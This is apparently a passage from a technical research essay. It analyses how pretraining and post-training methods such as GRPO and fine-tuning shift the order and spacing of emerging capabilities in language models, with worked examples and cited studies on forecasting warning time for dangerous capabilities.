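For warning time, the gap that matters is how much more pretraining the second capability needs than the first, so we have to track how the log-odds change as pretraining continues. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, so that adding 1 to x multiplies compute by ten. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model's log-odds are 2(x − 24) on task A and x − 26 on task B. If the threshold is a 50% success rate in one attempt, the model reaches A at x = 24 and B at x = 26, so B needs 100 times as much compute as A. Now suppose post-training adds the same amount to the log-odds of both tasks.

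| Rise in log-odds | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 26 | 2, with A first |
| 2 | 23 | 24 | 1, with A first |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 6 | 21 | 20 | 1, with B first |

When post-training raises both tasks' log-odds by the same amount, s, each task's threshold moves earlier in pretraining by s divided by the slope of its log-odds line. A's log-odds climb twice as fast with pretraining as B's, so A's threshold moves only half as far. As s grows, the gap between the two thresholds shrinks, closes and then reverses.

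If the slopes were equal, both thresholds would move by the same distance and the gap would stay the same. If the slopes were swapped, so that A had a slope of 1 and B a slope of 2, a rise of 2 would move A to 22 and B to 25, and the gap would widen from 2 to 3. The claim that gaps stay the same therefore depends on the extra assumption that the tasks improve at the same rate during pretraining, which does not follow from the reweighting view.

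A reversal is consistent with the earlier result that training preserves the ranking of tasks, because that ranking holds within a single model and the thresholds belong to different models. The two lines cross at x = 22, where the base model solves both tasks about 1.8% of the time. Below x = 22, the base model is more likely to solve B than A, though it rarely solves either. A large enough rise in log-odds makes both tasks pass 50% below x = 22, so B passes first.

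On the reweighting view, if training raises the log-odds of success by 6, a task reaches 50% after training if the base model solved it in about 0.25% of attempts. A base model with that success rate has an even chance of at least one success in 280 attempts, so the elicited threshold coincides with a latent threshold measured with about 280 samples. In the ideal case, then, pretraining settles the order as the one in which the base model first reaches some low success rate on each task. This may differ from the order in which the base model would become reliable on its own.

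That success rate may be too low to measure. With a rise of 12, the matching number of samples is about 113,000. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) points out that a model will usually fail all of 256 attempts whether its success rate is 0.1% or 0.001%. A forecaster who tests a base model a few hundred times therefore can't tell which of two such tasks is closer to its elicited threshold.

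### How realistic are straight lines and equal rises?

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* provides some support for the shape of the curves. It fits the scores of the best post-trained models with an S-shaped function of the logarithm of pretraining compute, which is equivalent to a straight line in log-odds apart from a floor and a ceiling. It also finds that the distance between base models and the best post-trained models varies with the task. Base models score close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on the hardest MATH problems and on following instructions.

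Raising two capabilities' log-odds by different amounts can change the gap between them even when their slopes are equal. If A and B both had a slope of 1 and a developer raised only B's log-odds, by 3, B's threshold would fall from 26 to 23, below A's threshold of 24. Some of the difference between benchmarks may come from base models' formatting errors, but those errors also matter when measuring what a user can get from the model.

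The rise may also depend on the amount of pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examined this with chess models trained first on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the share of puzzles solved by a roughly fixed amount. That amount grew with pretraining, about linearly in the logarithm of the number of tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same tendency in mathematics across checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

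If post-training raises log-odds more in models with more pretraining, gaps shrink even between tasks with equal slopes. Suppose A and B have log-odds of x − 24 and x − 26, and post-training adds x − 20 to each. A's threshold moves to 22 and B's to 23, so the gap halves. The chess result doesn't establish that the rise in log-odds grows with pretraining, because the researchers measured success rates. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a model at 1% to 2.7%, but a model at 20% to 40%, so stronger models would seem to gain more from training even if every model's log-odds rose equally.

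In their fine-tuning experiments, Snell and colleagues found that the threshold moved by a consistent amount for all three model sizes when they measured pretraining by prediction error. They did not test whether the gap between the thresholds on their two benchmarks stayed the same.

### Equal tasks with unequal results

Yang tested for a uniform response in real models. If training raised every task's log-odds equally, two problems with the same success rate before training would have the same success rate after it. Yang gave 1,060 competition mathematics problems to ProRL-1.5B, a public RLVR model, and to the model it started from, with 128 attempts per problem and a generous length limit. The starting model solved two AIME problems 14 times each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

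When Yang split the 128 attempts into two halves, the first problem had 53 successes in one half and 52 in the other, while the second problem had none in either, so the difference was not due to chance in sampling. Yang found similar scatter in all 20 comparisons, which included programming, several model families, and supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. No single curve from old success rate to new could explain the results of any comparison.

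On average, harder tasks gained only slightly more than easier ones, a mild compression within one model. If every task's log-odds rose equally, a plot of new log-odds against old would have a slope of 1. After allowing for the scatter and for tasks that fell to zero, Yang estimated a slope of 0.84 for ProRL-1.5B and 0.96 for DeepScaleR-1.5B. With a slope of 0.84, two tasks 5 apart in log-odds would end up 4.2 apart.

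For both models, 33 of the 1,060 problems (3.1%) moved the other way, from at least one success in 128 attempts to none. Some would have done so by chance, since a task with a true success rate of 1 in 128 yields no successes in 128 attempts about 37% of the time. But chance can't explain a fall from 14 successes to none. The failed attempts also followed a pattern, with more than 99% ending normally with a final answer and more than half giving the same wrong answer. Yang also gave ProRL-1.5B the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution on nine persistently difficult problems identified in an earlier test, and it still finished correctly only 17% of the time.

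Yang's explanation adds one term to the ideal formula to account for the possibility that training also sharpens the base model's output distribution, making likely responses more likely whether or not they are correct. The result for a task then depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. If they are scattered, none of them gains much, but if most of them are the same mistake, sharpening makes that mistake more likely relative to the correct answer. Two capabilities could therefore have the same latent threshold but quite different elicited thresholds. Counting the base model's successes would not reveal the difference, though counting how often it gives each wrong answer might.

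The choice of algorithm also affects the gap. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that common methods all push up the success rate p, but each maximizes a different function of it. REINFORCE, the simplest method, maximizes p, rejection fine-tuning maximizes log p, and GRPO maximizes approximately the arcsine of √p. The methods therefore differ in how much they favor easy tasks over hard ones. Suppose a model could adjust the log-odds of each task separately, with the 2% and 0.01% tasks from before. At the start of training, REINFORCE would raise the easier task's log-odds 196 times as fast as the harder one's, and GRPO 14 times as fast. Rejection fine-tuning would raise them about equally fast, but only if it kept sampling until it had the same number of correct answers to each, which would take an average of 50 attempts per correct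 answer on the easier task and 10,000 on the harder one.

That comparison concerns speed, whereas Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates where a round of GRPO would end if it ran to its exact optimum, and finds the opposite tendency. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the ideal rise in log-odds is about 1/(β√(p(1 − p))) rather than 1/β. That is roughly 7/β for the 2% task and 100/β for the 0.01% task. With an unusually heavy penalty of β = 10, the first round would take the easier task to 4% and the harder one to 69%. So even whether the tasks keep their ranking depends on the algorithm. Mroueh's result assumes that the model finds and learns from every rare success, which doesn't happen in real training on hard tasks.

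A real network also can't set each probability independently. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three symbols and succeeds if the first and last match. The model has no access to the first symbol when it writes the last. The ideal policy would keep all nine correct sequences in their original proportions. With 1/β = 5, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and with 1/β = 10 it put 97% on just one of them. It earned nearly full reward but rarely produced the other correct sequences. Something similar could happen between tasks in a large network, where improving one skill changes the parameters that another depends on.

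### Tasks that yield no successes

The ideal formula gives the 0.01% task the same help as the 2% task. Finite sampling does not. GRPO weights each attempt in a group by its advantage, which Cai and colleagues write as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε).

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the success. If all 16 fail, every rᵢ equals r̄, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update.

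In a group of 16 attempts, a model would succeed at least once 28% of the time on a task with a 2% success rate, and 0.16% of the time on a task with a 0.01% success rate. Out of 1,000 groups on each task, the model would learn something from about 276 on the first task and one or two on the second. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without sampling noise: under the KL-regularised objective, tasks with success rates near 0% or 100% offer almost no learning signal, and those in between offer the most.

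A cutoff is a crude model of the view that training works only at the edge of competence. Suppose training makes the model reliable at every task the base model solves at least 0.1% of the time (a log-odds of −6.9) and leaves its performance on all others unchanged. With the original lines for A and B, the base model reaches that level at x = 20.5 on A and 19.1 on B, so B becomes usable first. A uniform 6.9 rise in log-odds would produce the same thresholds. The edge-of-competence view and the reweighting view can therefore imply the same gap in pretraining, provided that every task has the same cutoff.

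The two views disagree about the checkpoints in between. At x = 20, the base model solves A about 0.03% of the time and B about 0.25%. A uniform rise of 6.9 would bring these to 25% and 71%. The cutoff would leave A at 0.03% and take B close to 100%. The gap in pretraining would be the same in both cases, but the cutoff would give developers much less warning, because they would see no sign of A in the finished model and then find it fully developed after a modest amount of further pretraining.

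The cutoff is also unlikely to be the same for every task. Allowing more attempts per problem lowers it. So does anything that gives mixed results in a group of attempts that would otherwise all fail, such as partial credit or the few teacher-written solutions in Cai and colleagues' curriculum. A developer who lowers the cutoff for one capability but not another changes the gap between them without changing the base model.

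### When small improvements compound

If reinforcement learning builds new strategies, estimates of the gap between two capabilities should start from the success rate on each step rather than on the whole task. In Wang and colleagues' account, the success rate on a task is the product of the success rates on its steps, so the effect of a small improvement per step depends on the length of the task. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises success on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%, and on a 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%.

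The log-odds of success rose by about 3.5 on the shorter task and about 5.7 on the longer one. A uniform improvement in the steps therefore helps the harder task more, which breaks the equal-rise rule and narrows the gap between the two. The model was about 24 times as likely to succeed on the shorter task as on the longer one before training, but only 1.35 times as likely afterwards.

Compounding need not shrink the gap in pretraining when the gap is measured as a ratio of compute. A model reaches 50% on the 20-step task when its error rate per step falls to about 3.4%, and on the 50-step task when it falls to about 1.4%. Suppose the error rate falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. The longer task then needs about six times as much pretraining compute as the shorter one. If post-training cuts the error rate tenfold at every checkpoint, the model reaches both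 thresholds with a hundredth of the compute, and the longer task still needs about six times as much as the shorter. The difference in tokens or money, however, shrinks to about a hundredth of its earlier size if both rise in proportion to compute.

These figures assume that errors are independent and can't be corrected. An agent that corrects its mistakes will do better on long tasks than the figures imply. If an agent repeats the same misunderstanding at every step, its success will depend more on that misunderstanding than on the number of steps.

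The gap changes more if reinforcement learning supplies the ability to combine steps, because each capability's threshold is then the point at which the base model has all the necessary parts. Suppose the base model would reliably solve one task at x = 24 and another at x = 26. If both tasks rely on the same parts, and the model has them all by x = 22, enough reinforcement learning might make both capabilities usable at about 22, and the gap would vanish. If the second task also needs a part that arrives only at x = 25, the gap would grow from 2 to 3. On this view, a forecaster should look for when the last essential part of each capability arrives.

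### How the spacing of training tasks affects progress

Whether training can combine the parts depends on the other tasks it includes. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed this for a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The network receives a list of L operations, has to apply them in order, and earns a reward only if its final result is right. It can already perform each operation but has to learn which one comes next.

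Let Δ be the margin, on a scale from 0 to 1, by which the network favors the right next step over an unrelated one. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on a task of L steps is approximately Δ^L, and that the learning signal is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ). Because of the Δ^L factor, long tasks give almost no learning signal at the start. With Δ = 0.5, the network succeeds at a 5-step task about 3% of the time and at a 45-step task about three times in a hundred trillion. The (1 − Δ) factor makes the signal from a task fade once the network has mastered it.

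If a training set mixes tasks of different lengths, the short ones raise Δ for all of them. When each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, the longer task starts to produce a signal before the shorter task's signal runs out, and progress is smooth. When the lengths are far apart, the shorter task's signal has almost gone before the longer task produces any, so training goes through a long plateau and then a sudden jump, similar to the plateaus Sun and colleagues saw.

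Huang and colleagues first checked this in small networks. With tasks of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on shorter tasks carried over efficiently to longer ones. With tasks of only 5 and 35 steps, performance on the longer task stayed near zero throughout training. Length alone can't explain that failure, since the networks made progress on the 45-step task in the first setup.

They then trained two language models to multiply whole numbers, using the number of digits as the measure of difficulty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned quickly when all its problems had 3 digits, or all had 4, passing 90% accuracy within 100 updates. When all had 5 digits, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. But when the training set included every length from 3 to 9 digits, the lengths became learnable one after another, from easy to hard. The same base model and algorithm therefore failed or succeeded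 at 5-digit multiplication depending on what else was in the training set, so the model's elicited threshold for that skill can't be a property of pretraining alone.

With only 3, 6 and 9 digits in the mixture, performance on 6-digit problems went through a long plateau and performance on 9-digit problems stayed at zero. The comparison with the other mixture is fairly clean, because 9-digit problems were the longest in both and made up a larger share of this one. The equivalent test on Qwen3-4B-Base is weaker evidence because it compared 4, 6 and 10 digits with 4, 10 and 18, so the hardest problems in the widely spaced set were also much harder. The hardest length never took off in the widely spaced runs, so they show the plateau that the theory predicts for it but not the jump.

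For two capabilities on the same scale of difficulty, such as short and long versions of one kind of task, the theory suggests that the easier one will still come first, but the gap between them depends on whether the training set includes tasks of intermediate difficulty. If it does, a developer can take one base model past both thresholds in a single run. Otherwise, the model may gain the first capability and show no trace of the second. Huang and colleagues varied only the length of a task, though, and acknowledge that hard problems may also require rarer skills or involve different subject matter. Practice at longer and longer cyber tasks would not necessarily bring a model closer to doing a biology task, and the theory does not predict the order of two capabilities that are not on the same scale.

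The table sets out what each view predicts and the assumptions that the prediction needs.

| View | Success rates at one checkpoint | Gap in pretraining | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only reweights, raising all log-odds equally | Ranking stays the same; differences grow, then shrink | Survives if tasks improve equally fast during pretraining; otherwise it can shrink, grow or reverse | Enough sampling to find rare successes; a KL penalty with a plain 0/1 reward; a network that can adjust each task separately |
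| Post-training only reweights, but also strengthens common mistakes | Tasks that began equal can end far apart | Unpredictable from success counts alone | Wrong answers are concentrated on some tasks and scattered on others |
| Reinforcement learning improves shared steps | Longer tasks gain more, so relative differences shrink | Survives as a ratio of compute if the error rate is a power law in compute and training cuts it by the same factor everywhere | Independent errors; a model that already tends to combine the steps |
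| Reinforcement learning builds new combinations | Tasks that the base model never solved can become reliable | Follows the arrival of each task's last essential part; shrinks if the parts are shared and can grow if one arrives late | Some route to a first reward, such as easier tasks or partial credit |
| The effect depends on the state of the base model | Tasks above a cutoff become reliable; those below barely change | Survives if tasks share a cutoff and improve equally fast; otherwise it depends on the training set | The cutoff is known before training, and the developer trains on both tasks with similar effort |

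## Whether pretraining produces a stable order at all

In every training run, a model acquires skills in some order. That order helps a developer anticipate the next model only if a new run, with different data and different random starting values, would produce a similar order.

### Why skills might arrive in a fixed order

The theoretical reason to expect a stable order comes largely from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that predicting text takes many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not. A quantum that helps with more predictions reduces the average error more, so an efficiently trained model should learn it earlier. On this account, models improve smoothly as they get larger because many small jumps add up.

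"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" treats what a network learns as a set of discrete skills, or quanta. The k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions p_k proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A network needs a fixed number τ of relevant examples to learn a quantum. Since D training examples include about D × p_k relevant ones, the network learns it once D reaches τ/p_k. Suppose one skill helps with one prediction in a million, another with one in 20 million, and each takes 1,000 relevant examples. The network learns the first after a billion training examples and the second after 20 billion. Two developers with similar text would get the same order and the same gap, but if one tripled the share of text relevant to the second skill, that developer's network would learn it after about 7 billion.

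Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of the same kind but very different frequencies, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the error on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at one. They interpret this as several quanta, or discrete skills, contributing to one prediction, but acknowledge that learning might be gradual. They also treat quanta as independent, but suggest that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others may be more realistic.

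Even if the usefulness of skills determines the order in which a model learns them, it may not determine how far apart they are learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a competing "domino" model, in which some skills start to develop only when others are complete. If a skill's usefulness is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the tenth skill takes 100 times as long to learn as the first under Michaud and colleagues' rule, but about 10 times as long under the domino model. The domino model's predictions seem to fit published scaling results somewhat better.

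### A common order across model families

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, with simple skills coming before the combinations that depend on them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a random string, giving the plural of a noun or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks combined simple ones, for example by translating "hola" into English and then reversing the letters. They ran all 91 tasks on nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 20 pretraining checkpoints, covering at most the first trillion tokens. They counted a task as having "emerged" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level, which was 80% in the main analysis.

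Copying emerged first, then simple string operations, then translation and world knowledge, with multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning towards the end. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, which include a tenth model, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

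For two particular capabilities, it is more useful to know how often they emerge in the same order in two models. If the rankings behave roughly like normally distributed scores without ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that about 81% of task pairs emerge in the same order in both models, and 0.64 means that about 73% do. Most of the pairs whose order differs are presumably tasks that emerge close together.

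Model size seems to have mattered more than training data. The order for OLMo-2 1B was closer to the order for Pythia-1.4B, an older model from another developer (0.92), than to the order for OLMo-2 13B (0.72). The orders for Amber and Crystal, two models with 7 billion parameters, matched at 0.87, although one model was trained mainly on ordinary text and the other on much more code. But all the tasks a model never learned tied for last place in its ranking, so the rankings of two small models that failed the same tasks automatically matched on those tasks.

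In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than any of its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three, so the expected order failed in 29% of cases. The three strongest exceptions all involved finding a first letter. The test may explain them, because the simple version could present a whole sentence, while combined versions presented a single word.

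Liu and colleagues also predicted accuracy on a combined task throughout training without using that task's scores. They averaged a model's internal activity on prompts it answered correctly, found other tasks with similar activity, and used the learning curves of those tasks. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When only simple tasks were available for comparison, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the simple tasks alone were a poor guide to when a combination would appear. Because the method needs some correct answers on the task being predicted, it can fill in a missing curve from a training run but can't forecast a capability that no available checkpoint has.

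### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with relative thresholds, which a model passes when it reaches some fraction of its own best score on the task.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
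| Half of the model's best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

A relative threshold corresponds to different levels of ability in different models. Suppose a small model never scores above 10% on a translation task, while a large one eventually reaches 90%. The small model reaches half its best score at 5%, perhaps early in training, and the large one at 45%, perhaps much later. The small model would then count as having learned to translate sooner, even though it can barely translate.

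Fixed thresholds matter for danger because the harm a model can do depends on how well it performs a task, not on how close it is to its own peak. But 80% accuracy in a base model marks neither a latent nor an elicited threshold. If post-training only reweights behaviors the base model already has, the relevant order is the one at some much lower success rate. That order may be different, and Liu and colleagues did not test thresholds that low.

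Checkpoints with the same accuracy can also differ in how much they gain from further training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of an OLMo model that each solved 3.5% of a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

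### How much depends on chance

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Liu and colleagues'. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each size. The tasks were single prompts, such as repeating a string from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, or working out that "Mary" is the person John gave something to.

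At the smaller sizes, one run could learn to repeat the string while another still failed after all 143,000 training steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The runs that succeeded learned it at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average and more reliably, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

The skills appeared abruptly, when parts of the network called attention heads learned which earlier tokens to draw on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with a skill into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing ability. In artificial tasks, longer inputs made the right patterns much harder to find.

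In one of those artificial tasks, chance changed the order itself. The network had to compute 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 input bits. Every output appeared in every example and followed the same kind of rule, so neither frequency nor the number of relevant bits favoured one over another. Networks with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

There is little conflict with the findings of Liu and colleagues, who compared tasks as different as copying and multi-step reasoning. Each of their models also started from a different random initialization, so chance could have changed the order, but the order mostly stayed the same. Suppose two skills emerge on average after 100 and 120 billion tokens, and chance shifts each independently with a standard deviation of 20 billion. They would swap places in about 24% of runs. If the second skill emerged after 300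 billion tokens on average, they would almost never swap.

The order in which models learn skills is more stable than the gaps between them. A rank correlation measures only order, so two models could correlate perfectly even if one learned the second skill 10 billion tokens after the first and the other took 300 billion. Liu and colleagues' result therefore gives little reason to expect the warning time between two capabilities to be the same across models, and the variation between seeds is a reason to doubt that it will be.

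Chance may still matter in today's much larger models, because the skills that became reliable with size were very simple. A capability that is only just within reach of the largest models may be as uncertain for them as repeating a string was for the smallest Pythia models. Testing this would require training a frontier model ten times or so, which would be very expensive.

### How data move the thresholds

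In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model in 80 different random ways, then continued its pretraining on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every copy scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. A model three times the size consistently reached that level with only 10% questions. A larger share of questions and a larger model both raised the probability of learning the skill, so a single run shows only one of a range of possible thresholds for learning it.

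Training data can change when a model learns many skills without changing their order much. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) compared four models with 254 million parameters on some of Liu and colleagues' tasks. One started from scratch, and the others first trained briefly on formal logic, simple algorithms or artificial languages. All four then trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. The logic model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the model that started from scratch. Correlations between the orders in which the four models learned the tasks ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, but each correlation covered only 10 to 15 tasks, and each model had only one full run.

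Larger changes in data affect capabilities less evenly. Baherwani and colleagues found that a similar warm-up made models with 160 million parameters repeat earlier text sooner but did not consistently help them continue a pattern, though they used only four seeds. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding reasoning examples to a trillion-token pretraining run improved performance by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), when developers hold such examples back for later stages, models need 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens before they begin to solve even questions that require linking two facts.

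These effects can be large for the amount of text involved. The OLMo model that Mao and colleagues studied solved 2.5% of their arithmetic problems at the end of its main pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. Training it on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture, about 0.1% more text, raised this to 13.5%. A developer can therefore move a threshold by choosing when to introduce a particular kind of data, and introducing code before biology could produce a different order of capabilities than introducing biology first.

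### Do simple tasks tell us about dangerous ones?

The agreement between models on simple tasks probably overstates how well they would agree on dangerous ones. Copying, plurals and small sums are common in any large collection of text, so different collections probably give models similar amounts of practice. Text on exploiting software flaws or handling viruses is much rarer, and its share could differ greatly between developers, especially if one deliberately removes it. By Michaud and colleagues' rule, a collection with a tenth the share of relevant text would have to be ten times as large to reach the same threshold. A later version of the theory, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), counts only distinct text, so repeating the same few documents would not make up the difference.

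Dangerous capabilities also combine many skills, which could make their timing either more or less predictable. If each skill adds a little to the chance of success, skills that appear early tend to offset those that appear late. If every skill is essential, one late skill delays the whole capability. For example, if a task requires 20 skills, and each is independently present in 95% of training runs at a given size, only 36% of runs would have all 20.

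There seems to be no study of harder tasks comparable to Liu and colleagues'. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked Pythia-2.8B's accuracy over the course of pretraining on one difficult task, putting objects in order from several clues. Accuracy was still zero after 10,000 steps, 24% after 50,000 and 50% at the end. This confirms that hard reasoning can develop late in training, but one task in one model can't show whether capabilities appear in a repeatable order.

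Qin and colleagues' scores for base models on agent tasks give a rough indication of whether pretraining produces a stable order. They used SWE-bench Verified for bug fixing, Terminal-Bench for command-line work, and BrowseComp-Plus for research across many documents. The table shows pass@1 for three Qwen base models.

| Base model | Fixing bugs | Command line | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
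| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |

Fixing bugs was the weakest of the three skills in the Qwen3 model and the strongest in both Qwen3.5 models. This result depends partly on the tools, since Qwen3.5-9B fixed 33.0% of the bugs instead of 21.9% when it used different agent software. The scores also don't prove that the models reached the thresholds in a different order, because a single training run could produce both rankings at different points if bug fixing improved faster than research. Still, a forecast for Qwen3.5 based on the Qwen3 ranking would have wrongly put research ahead of bug fixing.

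## Whether post-training keeps the order

Even if pretraining always produced the same order, post-training might rearrange it. Researchers can test this by comparing several models on one task or several tasks within one model, and the two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before post-training model X succeeds at 10% of cyber tasks and 5% of biology tasks, while model Y succeeds at 4% and 2%. Afterwards, X succeeds at 60% and 80%, and Y at 30% and 50%. X still beats Y at both kinds of task, so the ranking of models hasn't changed, but both models are now better at biology than at cyber. A developer can use the ranking of models to choose a base model, but needs the ranking of tasks to predict which dangerous capability will appear first.

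### Rankings of models

When models share their data and training recipe, their ranking after reinforcement learning closely follows how well they learned during pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports 36 runs with chess models of four sizes. The better a model had learned to predict human moves, the more puzzles of intermediate difficulty it solved after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern in mathematics. The link that Bansal and colleagues found between pass@k before and after reinforcement learning also concerns the ranking of models, not tasks.

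The ranking is harder to predict when the models come from different developers. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, to the finished versions their developers released. The base models' scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, such as MMLU, correlated only weakly with the finished models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. This may be partly because writing a good answer takes more than recalling facts.

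Li and colleagues found a better predictor by testing whether a base model can recognize a good answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote two responses of similar length, one that met every item on a checklist and one that failed selected items. A second language model checked both. A base model scored a point whenever it gave the better response a higher probability. These scores correlated with the finished models' results at 0.91 for following complex instructions, 0.80 for legal and financial work, 0.67 for medical advice and 0.62 for writing.

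The paper's headline figure of more than 90% therefore applies to only one of the four areas, and in that area the base model's perplexity did slightly better, at 0.93. For medical advice, however, perplexity was almost unrelated to the results, with a correlation of 0.04, while the new method would put roughly three in four pairs of models in the right order. The method also correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would overtake the larger Qwen2.5-7B when both received the same reinforcement learning on medical questions, though that experiment included only three models.

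Among the base models, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest on instructions and medical advice, Kimi-K2 on writing, and GLM-4.5 on legal and financial work. But the four tests differ in difficulty, so these scores can't show which kind of task any one model would master first.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also change the ranking. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* compared differently fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that their scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in their scores after reinforcement learning. In some cases, repeating the same examples up to eight times instead of twice made the model better after fine-tuning but worse after reinforcement learning. All the versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't have determined which scored higher in the end.

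### Do separate training runs unlock the same problems?

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, published in October 2026, Xiaoxian Duan ranked problems within a model. The study covers 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, eight starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan trained two of the resulting models, and other groups had released the rest. Duan gave the starting models up to 256 attempts at each competition mathematics problem and the trained models 64. For the main analysis, Duan took the problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts, and measured how much each run raised the success rate.

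A poor prediction of these gains could mean that the predictor is weak or that the gains are largely random. To tell these apart, Duan estimated how predictable the gains were. The method splits the runs into two halves, averages each problem's gain within each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of averages. If training unlocked problems at random, r would be close to zero. For two equal halves, the reliability of the average over all runs is

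R = 2r/(1 + r),

and no prediction made in advance can be expected to correlate with that average at more than √R, which Duan calls the noise ceiling. If the halves correlated at 0.65, for example, R would be about 0.79 and the ceiling about 0.89.

The actual ceilings were 0.89 for the distilled model and 0.90 for the other, counting only runs that did not descend from one another. These figures may be slightly too high because every gain is measured against the same estimate of the starting success rate, so an error in that estimate makes the runs look more alike. With separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84. For problems from competitions held in 2025 and 2026, the ceiling was 0.89 for both models, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the agreement.

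On average, different groups using different recipes unlocked much the same problems. Single runs were less predictable, which matters for a developer who post-trains a model only once. The pattern common to all runs accounted for only 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for the distilled model and 36% for the other. The limited number of attempts accounted for another 5 to 7%, and the rest was specific to the run.

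The two starting models' average gains were only weakly correlated (0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.42) across the 152 problems that both sometimes solved, but in no more than half of attempts. Runs from the same starting model agreed strongly with one another on these problems, so noise can't explain the difference between the models. For the distilled model, Duan also had a language model label each problem by features such as its topic, its number of steps and whether it needed a key insight. Together, these labels explained only about 2% of the predictable variation in gains.

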